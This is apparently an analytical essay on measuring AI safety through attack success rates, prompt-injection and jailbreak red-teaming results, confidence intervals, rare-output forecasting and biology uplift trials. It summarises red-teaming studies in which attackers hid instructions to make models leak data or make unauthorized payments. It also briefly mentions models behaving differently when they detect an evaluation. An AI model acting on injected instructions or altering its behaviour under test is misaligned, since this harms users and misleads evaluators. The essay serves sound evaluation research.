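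Applying the model to Opus 4.5 shows how uncertain extrapolation can be. The share of unbroken targets fell from 66.4% after ten tries to 37.0% after a hundred, which implies an α of about 0.25. If that trend continued, roughly 80% of the targets would be broken after 1,000 tries. If there were instead two kinds of target, one of them immune, the rate would still be 63%. The three published figures fit the two-kinds version better, since a beta curve fitted to the ten-try and hundred-try figures would put the single-try rate near 8%. But it is hard to believe that over a third of the targets are completely immune, and only more testing could settle the question.

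### What the Opus figures count

The Opus 4.5 figures come from a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page, to make the model act against its user's interests. This is a different danger from a user asking for help with a weapon.

According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, the attacks came from an arena run by Gray Swan, where thousands of expert red-teamers had competed to break leading models. Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several of those models, so the 4.7% is a rate for unusually strong attacks. The attackers' goals included getting models to leak confidential information, produce malicious code and make unauthorized payments. The card reports one set of results for hidden instructions alone and another that adds direct attacks and jailbreaks. Neither estimates how often Opus 4.5 would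 help a user who asked about biological weapons.

News coverage can easily misstate these conditions. VentureBeat attributed the 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% to coding environments, but the system card reports a separate test for coding, in which an automated attacker learned from its failures. That attacker succeeded against Opus 4.5 at most 0.7% of the time in one try and 17.5% within 200 tries. If every try had an independent 0.7% chance of success, the rate within 200 tries would have been about 75%, so here too some targets must have been much harder than others. Readers who relied on the article would think the model was far easier to attack during coding than Anthropic found.

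The model's task can matter more than the number of tries. For the later Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that no attack in a coding environment succeeded within 200 tries. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded in one try and 78.6% within 200. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-try rate to 57.1%.

Some of these tests appear to be small. In Anthropic's computer-use test of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack success rate within 200 tries was 85.7% without safeguards and 92.9% with them. These percentages match 12 out of 14 and 13 out of 14, which suggests the test had 14 targets. If so, attacks succeeded on only one more target with safeguards than without.

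More recent models do much better on a newer Gray Swan test of prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives these results from July 2026 for the chance of at least one success within 15 tries:

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
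| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2% with one attempt. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios where the model used a web browser.

Anthropic's rates of 33.6% within ten tries and 2.0% within fifteen came from different tests, so it would be wrong to treat the difference as a drop. The drop from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is better evidence of progress, because both models took the same test.

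This arithmetic assumes that the attacker's chances stay the same from one try to the next, but an attacker who learns from each failure can do better. *Adaptive Adversaries* describes an experiment in which a language model attacked other models in 21 scenarios and could read their earlier replies before it tried again. It succeeded 0–1% of the time on its first turn and between 8.3% and 19.0% of the time within 15 rounds. Fifteen independent tries with a 1% chance each would produce a success only about 14% of the time, and tries with a 0% chance would never succeed, so the attacker was probably improving.

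The results also depended on the attacker. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them alone. A success rate measured with one attacker may therefore leave out many weaknesses that another would find.

### Cisco's 88%

In July 2026, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* gave a much higher rate, 88%, in its headline. The article first repeats a Wall Street Journal report that researchers at Cisco, the networking company, got information about biological weapons out of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. It then says that the team tested 15 models, with success rates from 8% to 88%. Most readers would conclude that one of the models answered 88% of questions about biological weapons.

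That conclusion would be wrong because the range comes from *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco report from May that covers harmful content in general and gives no success rate for biological weapons. The five-turn result shows only that an attack can succeed on three chatbots, and the article doesn't give the number of attempts.

Conley and Chang counted 6,986 attacks, on a wide mix of topics, in which the attacker could adapt over several turns. Across all 15 models, 61% of the 75 attacks about murder succeeded, but only 4% of the 54 about bomb threats did. Some other categories, such as branded content and attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions, were far less dangerous than weapons. Most categories had only about five attacks per model, so even a category for biological weapons would have provided little evidence about any one model.

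The team deliberately included prompts with high success rates, and warns that the results don't show how common such failures are in the real world. It also tested the underlying models without the filters and instructions that a company might add to a finished product.

The least clear part is who or what judged the attacks. Each attack in Cisco's data was already labelled as a success or failure. Conley and Chang used these labels without rechecking them, and they don't report how much of the labelling people did and how much was automatic. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the successes contained something usable.

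The 88% rate applies only to Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, with its reasoning mode switched off. With reasoning switched on, the rate was 43%. A user of the same product could face either rate, depending on a setting that someone else may have chosen.

Cisco's report also compares these conversations with 30,090 single-prompt attacks. The success rate rose from 2% with single prompts to 11% in conversations for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 18% to 73% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Persistence probably explains much of these increases, but the rate for Amazon's Nova Lite fell from about 64% to 29%. Extra turns alone can't explain that drop, because an attacker with several turns can always stop after the first. The two sets of attacks must have differed in other ways, such as their topics or methods. *Adaptive Adversaries* gives clearer evidence about persistence because its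 scenarios and scoring stayed the same.

The comparison does support the report's main practical advice, to test models with both single-prompt and conversational attacks. Gemini 3 Pro appeared much safer than Nova Lite when tested only with single prompts, but the ranking reversed when they were tested only with conversations.

### Test prompts and real requests

Even a careful test measures success only on the prompts it includes. Kaur compared two widely used collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that real people had sent to chatbots. On two standard measures of text similarity, one based on shared words and one on meaning, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries.

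This is partly to be expected, since most people ask chatbots about homework, recipes and computer code, and a test of dangerous requests shouldn't look like that. Kaur says that her comparison covers ordinary use and doesn't show how much the test prompts differ from real attackers' requests, which they might resemble quite closely.

Her more troubling finding is that the two collections differ from each other about as much as they differ from real queries. If both were good samples of what attackers ask, we would expect them to be more alike. So a model could do well on one collection and still be weak on the requests in the other.

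The mismatch can make a measured rate too low or too high. Suppose a model refuses all 500 prompts in an English-language test but often gives harmful answers to the same requests in Swahili. Its measured rate would be zero, but Swahili speakers could still get the answers. Cisco's measured rate could be too high, because the team chose many of its prompts for their high success rates, and a typical malicious user may write much weaker ones.

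Adding more prompts of the same kind would only give a more precise rate for the wrong mixture of requests, without fixing either problem. Kaur argues that researchers should build a collection of real attack attempts, and that this is more urgent than making the existing tests larger. As far as she knows, no large public collection exists.

Developers do have such material in their own records, including the conversations of the hundreds of ChatGPT users mentioned earlier who asked about poisons and biological weapons. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, some of them received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. These requests came from real users, so they avoid the problem of artificial test prompts. But the article doesn't give the number of such requests or refusals, so readers can't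 calculate a success rate from it.

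## How far one success should move an estimate

When testers do report the number of attempts, even one success puts limits on the underlying rate, though very loose ones. Suppose they run a fixed number of independent attacks and exactly one succeeds. The standard exact method gives these 95% confidence intervals:

| Attacks | Successes | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
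| 10 | 1 | 10% | 0.25% to 44.5% |
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 0.025% to 5.4% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.0025% to 0.56% |

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time. For one success in 100 attacks, the upper end is 5.4%, the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of one success or none. The lower end is 0.025%, or about one in 4,000, the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of at least one success.

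The first row applies to the virologist in the invented example if she was the only expert who tried. Her success is compatible with any success rate among experts from 2.5% to 100%.

In the other three rows, the upper end is roughly 200 times the lower end. If there is still only one success, running more attacks moves the interval down but leaves that ratio about the same. More successes reduce the ratio. Ten successes in 1,000 attacks would give an interval of 0.48% to 1.8%, with the upper end less than four times the lower. For the four harmful prompts out of 328 in Anthropic's test of Claude 2, Kaur calculates an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

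These intervals account only for chance, not for unsuitable requests or an unreliable judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 red-teaming papers and compares eight judges on the same outputs. In one comparison it reports, the choice of judge and cutoff changed which model looked more robust.

### Stopping at the first success

The table assumes that the testers fixed the number of attacks in advance. A red-teamer may instead stop at the first success. If her attacks are independent and the hundredth is the first to succeed, the interval is 0.025% to 3.7%.

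The upper end is lower than the 5.4% in the table because her first 99 attempts all have to fail. At a rate of 5.4%, the chance of that is only 0.4%. It reaches 2.5% only when the rate falls to 3.7%. *Improved interval estimation of negative binomial parameters* (Doi, Holladay and Schilling, 2024) describes this calculation as the natural counterpart of the one behind the table. The paper also offers a method that gives shorter intervals for the expected number of failures, but no method can give a very precise estimate from one success.

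Estimating the rate itself is harder. Dividing one by the number of tries it took to succeed gives an estimate that is too high on average. If the true rate is 1%, this estimate averages 4.7% over many repetitions, because a few lucky testers succeed on the first or second try and report 100% or 50%.

Statisticians call an estimate unbiased if it is right on average. According to Lengyel's *Note on the Unbiased Estimation of a Function of the Parameter*, the only unbiased estimate of the success rate from a run that stops at the first success is 100% if the first try works and 0% otherwise. If the true rate is 1%, one run in a hundred gives an estimate of 100% and the others give 0%, so the average is 1%.

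The unbiased estimate is useless in practice. It is 100% if the first attack succeeds and zero if the first success comes later, whether on try 2 or try 2,000. A tester could therefore have to report a rate of zero while holding proof that the attack can work. The function described in R Documentation's *egeom {EnvStats}* doesn't allow the unbiased method for a single observation. Lengyel notes that a biased estimate can have a smaller error, so there is no good reason to insist on an unbiased one here.

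The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a better procedure in 1945. The tester continues until she has a set number of successes, *n*, then divides *n* − 1 by one less than the number of attacks. For example, if her third success comes on the 201st attack, the estimate is 2 ÷ 200, or 1%. The estimate is unbiased whenever *n* is at least 2. When successes are rare, the typical error is about the true rate divided by √(*n* − 2), so stopping at eleven successes gives an error of about a third of the rate. At a rate of 1%, eleven successes would take about 1,100 attacks.

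Some statisticians think the reason for stopping an experiment shouldn't affect how its data are interpreted. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), a critical blog post, quotes Edwards, Lindman and Savage, who argued in 1962 that data mean the same whether researchers fixed the number of observations in advance or stopped once the data met some criterion. On this view, 99 failures followed by a success are the same evidence under either plan, because that exact sequence has probability *p*(1 − *p*)^99 in both cases. The post objects that this leaves no way to take account of researchers who continue until they get the result they want.

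The dispute makes little difference in this example, since the two upper ends are 5.4% and 3.7%. Both sides also need to know about the 99 failures, which are most of the evidence and are left out when a tester reports only the success.

### The missing denominator

Suppose expert campaigns against a model succeed either 10% or 1% of the time. A campaign is one tester's whole connected effort, such as the virologist's two days. If a company hires one expert and she succeeds, that result is ten times as likely under the higher rate. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now be 91% sure of the higher one.

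Now suppose that 100 experts ran independent campaigns and the public learns only that at least one succeeded. At least one success was practically certain if the rate was 10%, and still had a 63% chance if the rate was 1% (1 − 0.99^100). The news therefore favours the higher rate by only about 1.6 to 1, which would raise the same person's probability for that rate from 50% to 61%. The published transcript could be identical in both cases.

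If the company then reveals that the other 99 campaigns failed, the evidence favours the 1% rate by about 1,250 to 1. About 24 failures are enough to cancel the original 10-to-1 evidence. If thirty other experts had tried and failed, as in the opening section's example, the virologist's success and their failures together would slightly favour the lower rate, by 1.7 to 1.

Readers often don't know how many campaigns there were, and guessing an average doesn't work well. If a reader thinks one campaign and 100 campaigns are equally likely, a report of at least one success should favour the 10% rate by about 1.7 to 1. That is much closer to the ratio for 100 campaigns (1.6) than to the ratio for one (10), because 100 campaigns are far more likely to produce a success.

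Selective publication hides the number of attempts in the same way. If a hundred research groups attack a model and only the successful ones write papers, readers will probably see a success whether the rate is 10% or 1%. This can happen without bad faith, because failed attacks are hard to publish. The scientists who gave The New York Times more than a dozen chatbot conversations presumably picked alarming ones. That makes sense if the aim is to show what can happen, but the collection can't show how often it happens.

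A developer can also select results that make its model look safe. Suppose an unsafe model has a 30% chance of passing each version of a safety test. A developer that runs five independent versions has an 83% chance of getting at least one pass, and could publish only that result. Kaur recommends that developers register their harm categories, sampling plans and decision criteria before they decide whether to release a model. If they also registered each campaign before it began, outsiders could count the ones that failed.

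### One harmful output against a clean test

In her July 2026 preprint, Kaur calculates how much evidence one success provides, first about whether a model can do something at all and then about how often it does it.

Suppose testers get a harmful output and reproduce it. Their procedure has some false-positive probability, the chance that it would report such an output from a model that can't produce one. Kaur gives the likelihood ratio as 1 divided by this probability. If it is 1%, the finding favours the hypothesis that the model can produce the output over the hypothesis that it can't by 100 to 1. A test that finds no harmful outputs gives almost no evidence about whether the model can produce one, because a model that does so very rarely would usually pass too.

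The formula assumes that the procedure would certainly succeed if the model were capable. If it would succeed only one time in ten, the ratio falls from 100 to 10. A success can also look like stronger evidence than it is when the number of campaigns is unreported. If a hundred campaigns each have an independent 1% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 63%, so a report that somebody succeeded would favour capability by at most 1.6 to 1.

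A second, independent check of the output strengthens the evidence a great deal, because the likelihood ratios of the two checks multiply. In the two-judge example from Noumi and colleagues, the ratios are 3 and 8.5, so an answer that both judges flag has a combined likelihood ratio of 25.5.

For the question of how often, Kaur compares two possible harm rates, one twice the other. Her main example uses rates of 0.1% and 0.05% and a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. The probability that all 520 outputs are harmless is 0.999^520 at the higher rate and 0.9995^520 at the lower. For exactly one harmful output, the calculation multiplies the number of prompts, the harm rate and the probability that the other 519 outputs are harmless. The results are:

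| Result of the test | Probability at 0.1% | Probability at 0.05% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful outputs | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 |
| Exactly one | 30.9% | 20.1% | 1.54 |

The clean test favours the lower rate by 1.3 to 1, and the single harmful output favours the higher rate by 1.54 to 1. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would become 56% sure of the lower rate after the clean test, or 61% sure of the higher rate after the harmful output, so neither result should change anyone's mind very much.

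Kaur expresses these ratios in bits, where each bit of evidence doubles the odds. The clean test provides 0.375 bits and the harmful output 0.625. A single harmful output can favour the higher of these rates by at most one bit, because doubling the rate doubles the chance of harm on any given prompt, while the 519 harmless outputs count against the higher rate. As harm becomes rarer, the harmless outputs matter less and the ratio approaches 2 to 1, or one bit.

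When harm is more common, the comparison changes. At a rate of 1%, a tester should expect about five harmful outputs from 520 prompts, and at 0.5% she should expect between two and three. A single one is therefore fewer than expected, and it favours the lower rate:

| Rates compared | No harmful outputs | Exactly one harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for the lower | 6.8 to 1 for the lower |
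| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower | 1.8 to 1 for the lower |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower | 1.5 to 1 for the higher |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower | 1.95 to 1 for the higher |

One harmful output and a clean test carry equal weight as evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13%, or one in 750. The harmful output is stronger evidence if the higher rate is below that, and the clean test is stronger if it is above. If the higher rate is twice that, one harmful output doesn't favor either rate. When one rate is double the other, the two results carry equal weight at a higher rate of approximately ln 2 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of prompts. With 100,000 prompts, that is about one in 144,000.

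Kaur warns that the 100-to-1 evidence from a harmful output can't validly be compared with the 1.3-to-1 evidence from a clean test, because the first figure is about whether the model can produce the output and the second is about how often it does. Comparing them in bits would make the harmful output look about eighteen times as informative as the clean test.

Kaur also calculates how many prompts a clean test needs to shift the odds by a factor of two. It needs 138 when the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, but 138,629 when they are 0.001% and 0.0005%. If a test can include at most 100,000 prompts and the lower rate is half the higher one, a clean result can't shift the odds that far once the higher rate is below about 0.0014%. She doesn't claim that the rate for any type of weapon is below this limit, since the true rates are largely unmeasured. How much evidence a developer should demand also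 depends on the consequences of being wrong.

The preprint has a single author, but its mathematics is elementary and easy to check. Its assumptions are more open to dispute. One is that the two rates are fixed in advance, and the result depends heavily on which rates are chosen. If they were 0.1% and 0.01%, one harmful output in 520 would favour the higher rate by 6.3 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1. The one-bit limit applies only to rates that differ by a factor of two.

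Most people consider more than two success rates possible, so they can start with a beta distribution, the flexible curve from the previous section, and update it. How far one success moves their estimate depends on how much reason they had to trust it. Suppose two people both expect 1% of campaigns to succeed. One is as confident as if she had already seen 100 campaigns, so one new success moves her estimate to about 2% (2 ÷ 101). The other is only as confident as if he had seen ten, so the same success moves his estimate to 10% (1.1 ÷ 11).

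### Why an expert's campaign is one trial

The calculations also assume that trials are independent. OpenStax's *Geometric Distribution*, a textbook chapter on waiting for a first success, says that its model assumes a constant chance of success and can't account for learning in tasks that take skill, such as hitting a baseball.

An expert red-teamer uses each reply to choose her next question, so her probes are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. Kaur therefore counts a hundred linked probes by one expert as a single trial.

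Suppose the virologist succeeds on her hundredth question. If each question counts as a separate trial in a fixed test, the 95% interval for the success rate per question is 0.025% to 5.4%. If the whole campaign counts as one trial, the interval is 2.5% to 100%. A developer worried about skilled attackers needs the second interval, because it is for the chance that a campaign succeeds.

Miscounting is even more misleading when the expert fails. Failing all of a hundred independent trials would put the upper end of the 95% interval at 3.6%, while one failed campaign puts it at 97.5%. Kaur calls this miscounting the most likely way to misuse her method in the evaluator's favour.

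To get a second trial, the company has to rerun the procedure from the start, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Ten experts who share notes every evening may be excellent at finding weaknesses, since they can build on each other's progress, but their campaigns aren't independent, so they give much less information about how often a separate expert would succeed.

Scripted tests have a milder form of the same problem. They often include many prompts written from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information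 as 153 independent ones.

Correlation between prompts can greatly weaken the evidence from a test with no harmful outputs. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, 520 independent prompts without a harmful output favour the lower rate by 13.7 to 1. If clustering reduces the effective number of prompts to 153, the ratio is only about 2.2 to 1. Kaur says that using the reduced number in the formula is only a rough approximation, and recommends a model that includes the correlation directly. But a clean result is always more likely with clustered prompts than with independent ones, so correcting for clustering weakens the evidence for the lower rate.

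### Attacks that work on every model

An attack that usually succeeds may reveal little about the model. If an expert gets dangerous help from 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, her success with a new model gives no information about whether that model is safe. "Safe" here means the risk is acceptable, so a safe model can still fail occasionally.

Kaur calls the ability to tell the two kinds apart discrimination. Her analysis concentrates on failed attacks, but the same two percentages also show what a success is worth. All the percentages in this table are illustrative:

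| Success against unsafe models | Success against safe models | One success favours "unsafe" by | One failure favours "safe" by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.06 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 50 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 |

The attack in the last row is the most informative of the four when it succeeds, but it usually fails, so its attack success rate would make it look like the worst method. The attack in the second row would look much better, although a success with it should hardly change anyone's opinion of the model.

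A campaign that discriminates well can replace a very large scripted test. In Kaur's calculation, one failed 90%-and-10% campaign provides as much evidence as a test of about 4,400 prompts that finds no harmful responses, when the test is used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. Five independent failures of the 90%-and-85% attack provide slightly less evidence than one failure of the 90%-and-10% attack.

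If Amy Chang of Cisco is right about persistent users, a sufficiently persistent expert will eventually get past the safeguards of safe and unsafe models alike. The expert's success would prove that a model can fail, but not that it is worse protected than others. To compare models, the expert could record how much effort each one took, or set a time limit short enough that attacks on well-protected models usually fail.

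Testers can estimate the first percentage with a positive control, a model they know has the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them. SecureBio's railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra could serve as a control for tests of ability, but it would be less suitable for tests of safeguards, because a model with no safeguards is easier to attack than one with weak safeguards. A control can also mislead if the model under test behaves differently when it detects an evaluation.

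The success rate against safe models is harder to estimate, because testers first have to establish that a model is safe. When they can't, they can use the highest plausible rate to avoid overstating the evidence. If an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and might work on up to half of safe ones, a success should multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by no more than 1.8.

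## Worst-case risk and typical-user risk

Whether a model's risk is acceptable also depends on who uses it. Worst-case risk is the harm that the most capable and persistent plausible attacker could do with the model. For biological weapons, that attacker might be a trained virologist with a laboratory and a year to work. Typical-user risk is the harm to expect from the way people actually use the model. Most users want help with an email or homework, and any harm is usually accidental, for example because someone followed bad medical advice.

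These definitions largely leave out people who intend harm but have ordinary skill, such as an angry student who has never worked in a laboratory. Such people are so rare that they barely affect an average over all users, and they are much less capable than the virologist, so a worst-case test doesn't represent them either.

An expert red-teamer's success is direct evidence about worst-case risk, because she has roughly the skills of the attacker she stands in for. It is hardly evidence about typical users, who would never ask the questions she asked. It is evidence about the risk from ordinary attackers only if they could get the same answer with cruder questions or a technique copied from an expert, notice any mistakes in the answer, and carry out the practical work.

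The most capable attacker is not always the one who gains most from a model. On the ladder that CSIS describes, a national weapons programme with its own virologists already has every rung, while a biology graduate with good laboratory skills but no experience with viruses may lack only one or two. If worst-case risk means the most harm the model could add, testers should imitate both the graduate and the programme's virologists.

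### Expected harm as a product

Expected harm is the average harm, weighted by how likely each outcome is. For any group of people it is:

number who try × chance of getting the help × chance that the help is usable × chance of carrying the act through × size of the harm

Each chance applies only to people who have got through the earlier steps. An attack success rate estimates the chance of getting the help, and leaves the other four factors open. In these two examples, all the numbers are invented:

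| | Online fraud | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| People who try in a year | 2,000,000 | 100 |
| Chance of getting the help | 0.1% | 80% |
| Chance that it is usable | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of carrying the act through | 20% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Harm per completed act | $10,000 | 50 deaths |
| Expected harm in a year | $2 million | 0.2 deaths |

The safeguards against fraud fail only once in 1,000 attempts, but so many people try that 200 of them still complete a fraud. The safeguards against biological attacks fail four times out of five, but the practical work of carrying out an attack stops nearly everyone, so the expected number of attacks is one in 250 years. Halving that failure rate would prevent one expected death in ten years.

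The biological result depends heavily on the last two factors. If an attack started a pandemic that killed a million people, the expected harm would be 4,000 deaths a year instead of 0.2. Nobody has measured whether the chance of completing such an attack is one in 10,000 or one in a million.

The calculation also has to treat each group of attackers separately, rather than average each factor over everyone who tries and then multiply the averages. In a hypothetical group of 990 ordinary attackers and 10 experts, the ordinary attackers get help 1% of the time, and 0.01% of those who get it carry out an attack. For the experts, the figures are 50% and 10%. If all the help is usable, the experts account for 0.5 expected attacks and the ordinary attackers for 0.001. Using the averages for all 1,000 people, 1.5% and 0.11%, gives only 0.016 expected attacks, about a thirtieth of the true figure,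 because the people who are good at getting help are also good at using it.

The product also includes harm that would have happened without the model. If 150 of the 200 fraudsters would have succeeded using a search engine instead, the model is responsible for only 50 frauds.

### Forecasting rare outputs

Popular models answer billions of queries a day, so even a failure too rare to appear in a test of 1,000 prompts can happen often. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to predict such failures before a model's release.

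Jones and colleagues, like Feng and colleagues, assign each query its own probability of producing the harmful output, which they call the query's elicitation probability. A query that gets a refusal 999 times out of 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%.

Much of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger sample will usually contain more effective ones. Jones and colleagues found that this increase often follows a regular curve. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. When *n* is large, approximately:

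−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

The constants *C* and *k* come from fitting a line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test after a logarithmic transformation. The formula is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century.

An invented example shows how the forecast works:

| One query in | −ln *Q* | Elicitation probability |
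|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.0045% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.67% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 8.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.25 | 29% |

The test covers the first two rows, where −ln *Q* halves as *n* grows tenfold. The forecast assumes this halving continues. A developer who sent each of 1,000 queries once would probably have seen no harmful output, but 100,000 queries would likely include one that produces harmful output more than a quarter of the time.

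To check the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 queries about each. They fitted the curve to between 100 and 1,000 queries, then predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and their base models.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, however, so a forecast could miss by a huge factor without changing any decision. A simpler curve fitted to all the queries had a larger average error, about 250-fold. It was also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for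 the new method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same help. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their predictions of whether the best query would work on more than half of its tries were correct 75% of the time. A keyword doesn't show that an answer is usable, so even this test measures only the chance of getting something that looks like help.

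They also forecast the chance that at least one query in a large set produces the harmful output when each is sent once. This chance can be high even if no single query reliably produces that output. If each of 500,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for repeated tries, except that the tries come from many people instead of one persistent attacker.

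Jones and colleagues tested the method on sets of queries at most a thousand times larger than the sample, but a real deployment can be far larger. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, and the simulated attackers didn't learn from their failures. So the method is better suited to typical users and unsophisticated attackers than to an expert who rewrites her question after every refusal. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage and repeating the forecast on live traffic, which would help as long as future users resemble past ones.

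Researchers have continued to work on this problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) cites Jones and colleagues, a 2026 paper on estimating tail risks, and a March 2026 exercise that used representative prompts to estimate how GPT-5.4 Thinking would behave. Jones and colleagues left open which queries to test, and using representative prompts is one way to choose them.

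### Novices in the laboratory

The later factors in the product are harder to measure, because someone has to watch people try to use the model's help. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post by METR (2026), a group that tests AI models. This was a good reason to study people using such models, because it was unclear whether access to one would let beginners do anything at a laboratory bench that they couldn't do before.

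*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial that CSIS cites. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use. The models ran without filters for dangerous content, so the trial mostly measured what novices can do with AI help rather than how easily they can get that help.

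Four people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet-only rate is exactly 6.6%, the true rate with models could be from about 1.6% to 17%. The trial gives no sign that models helped novices finish, but it can't rule out that models more than doubled the chance of finishing.

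Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. In a companion survey, specialists and forecasters with strong track records predicted that 12% would finish with the internet and 27% with models. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, lists the respondents as 30 forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Because so few participants finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

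The partial results were more favourable to the models. With models, 68.8% of participants succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that models raise the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. The evidence best supports a modest benefit, though no benefit is still possible.

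The participants differed from real attackers in ways that could bias the result in either direction. They didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, which would make their work easier than an attacker's. But they had only eight weeks, couldn't study at home, and weren't allowed to ask anyone for advice. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

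### Was it the hands or the advice?

A common explanation for the low completion rates is that laboratory work takes tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. If that is right, better chatbots may not help novices much. But if the participants failed because the models gave them bad advice, completion rates could rise with the next generation of models.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for the answer in the participants' conversations and notebooks. They focused on one task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, then assemble the pieces by hand. Choosing the pieces needs only a computer, so a good model should be able to do it.

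At least some of the failures among people with models came from using the wrong pieces or an unworkable method, before the manual work began. In the original analysis, 56 of these people had requested the right pieces but only 12 completed the task, which made the manual work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, and according to the notebooks, only 29 used both the right pieces and a workable method in their last attempt. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the manual work was 41% rather than 21%. The 29 may have been unusually able, so 41% is probably too high for the whole group.

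Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. They expect that new trials could find more uplift. This is plausible, but better answers to old questions don't show that a model can get a beginner through eight weeks of work. No laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early November 2026.

A newer study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), does show large effects on work that people can do at a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with models also beat experts without them on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Safeguards seem to have been a minor obstacle, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potential for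 misuse.

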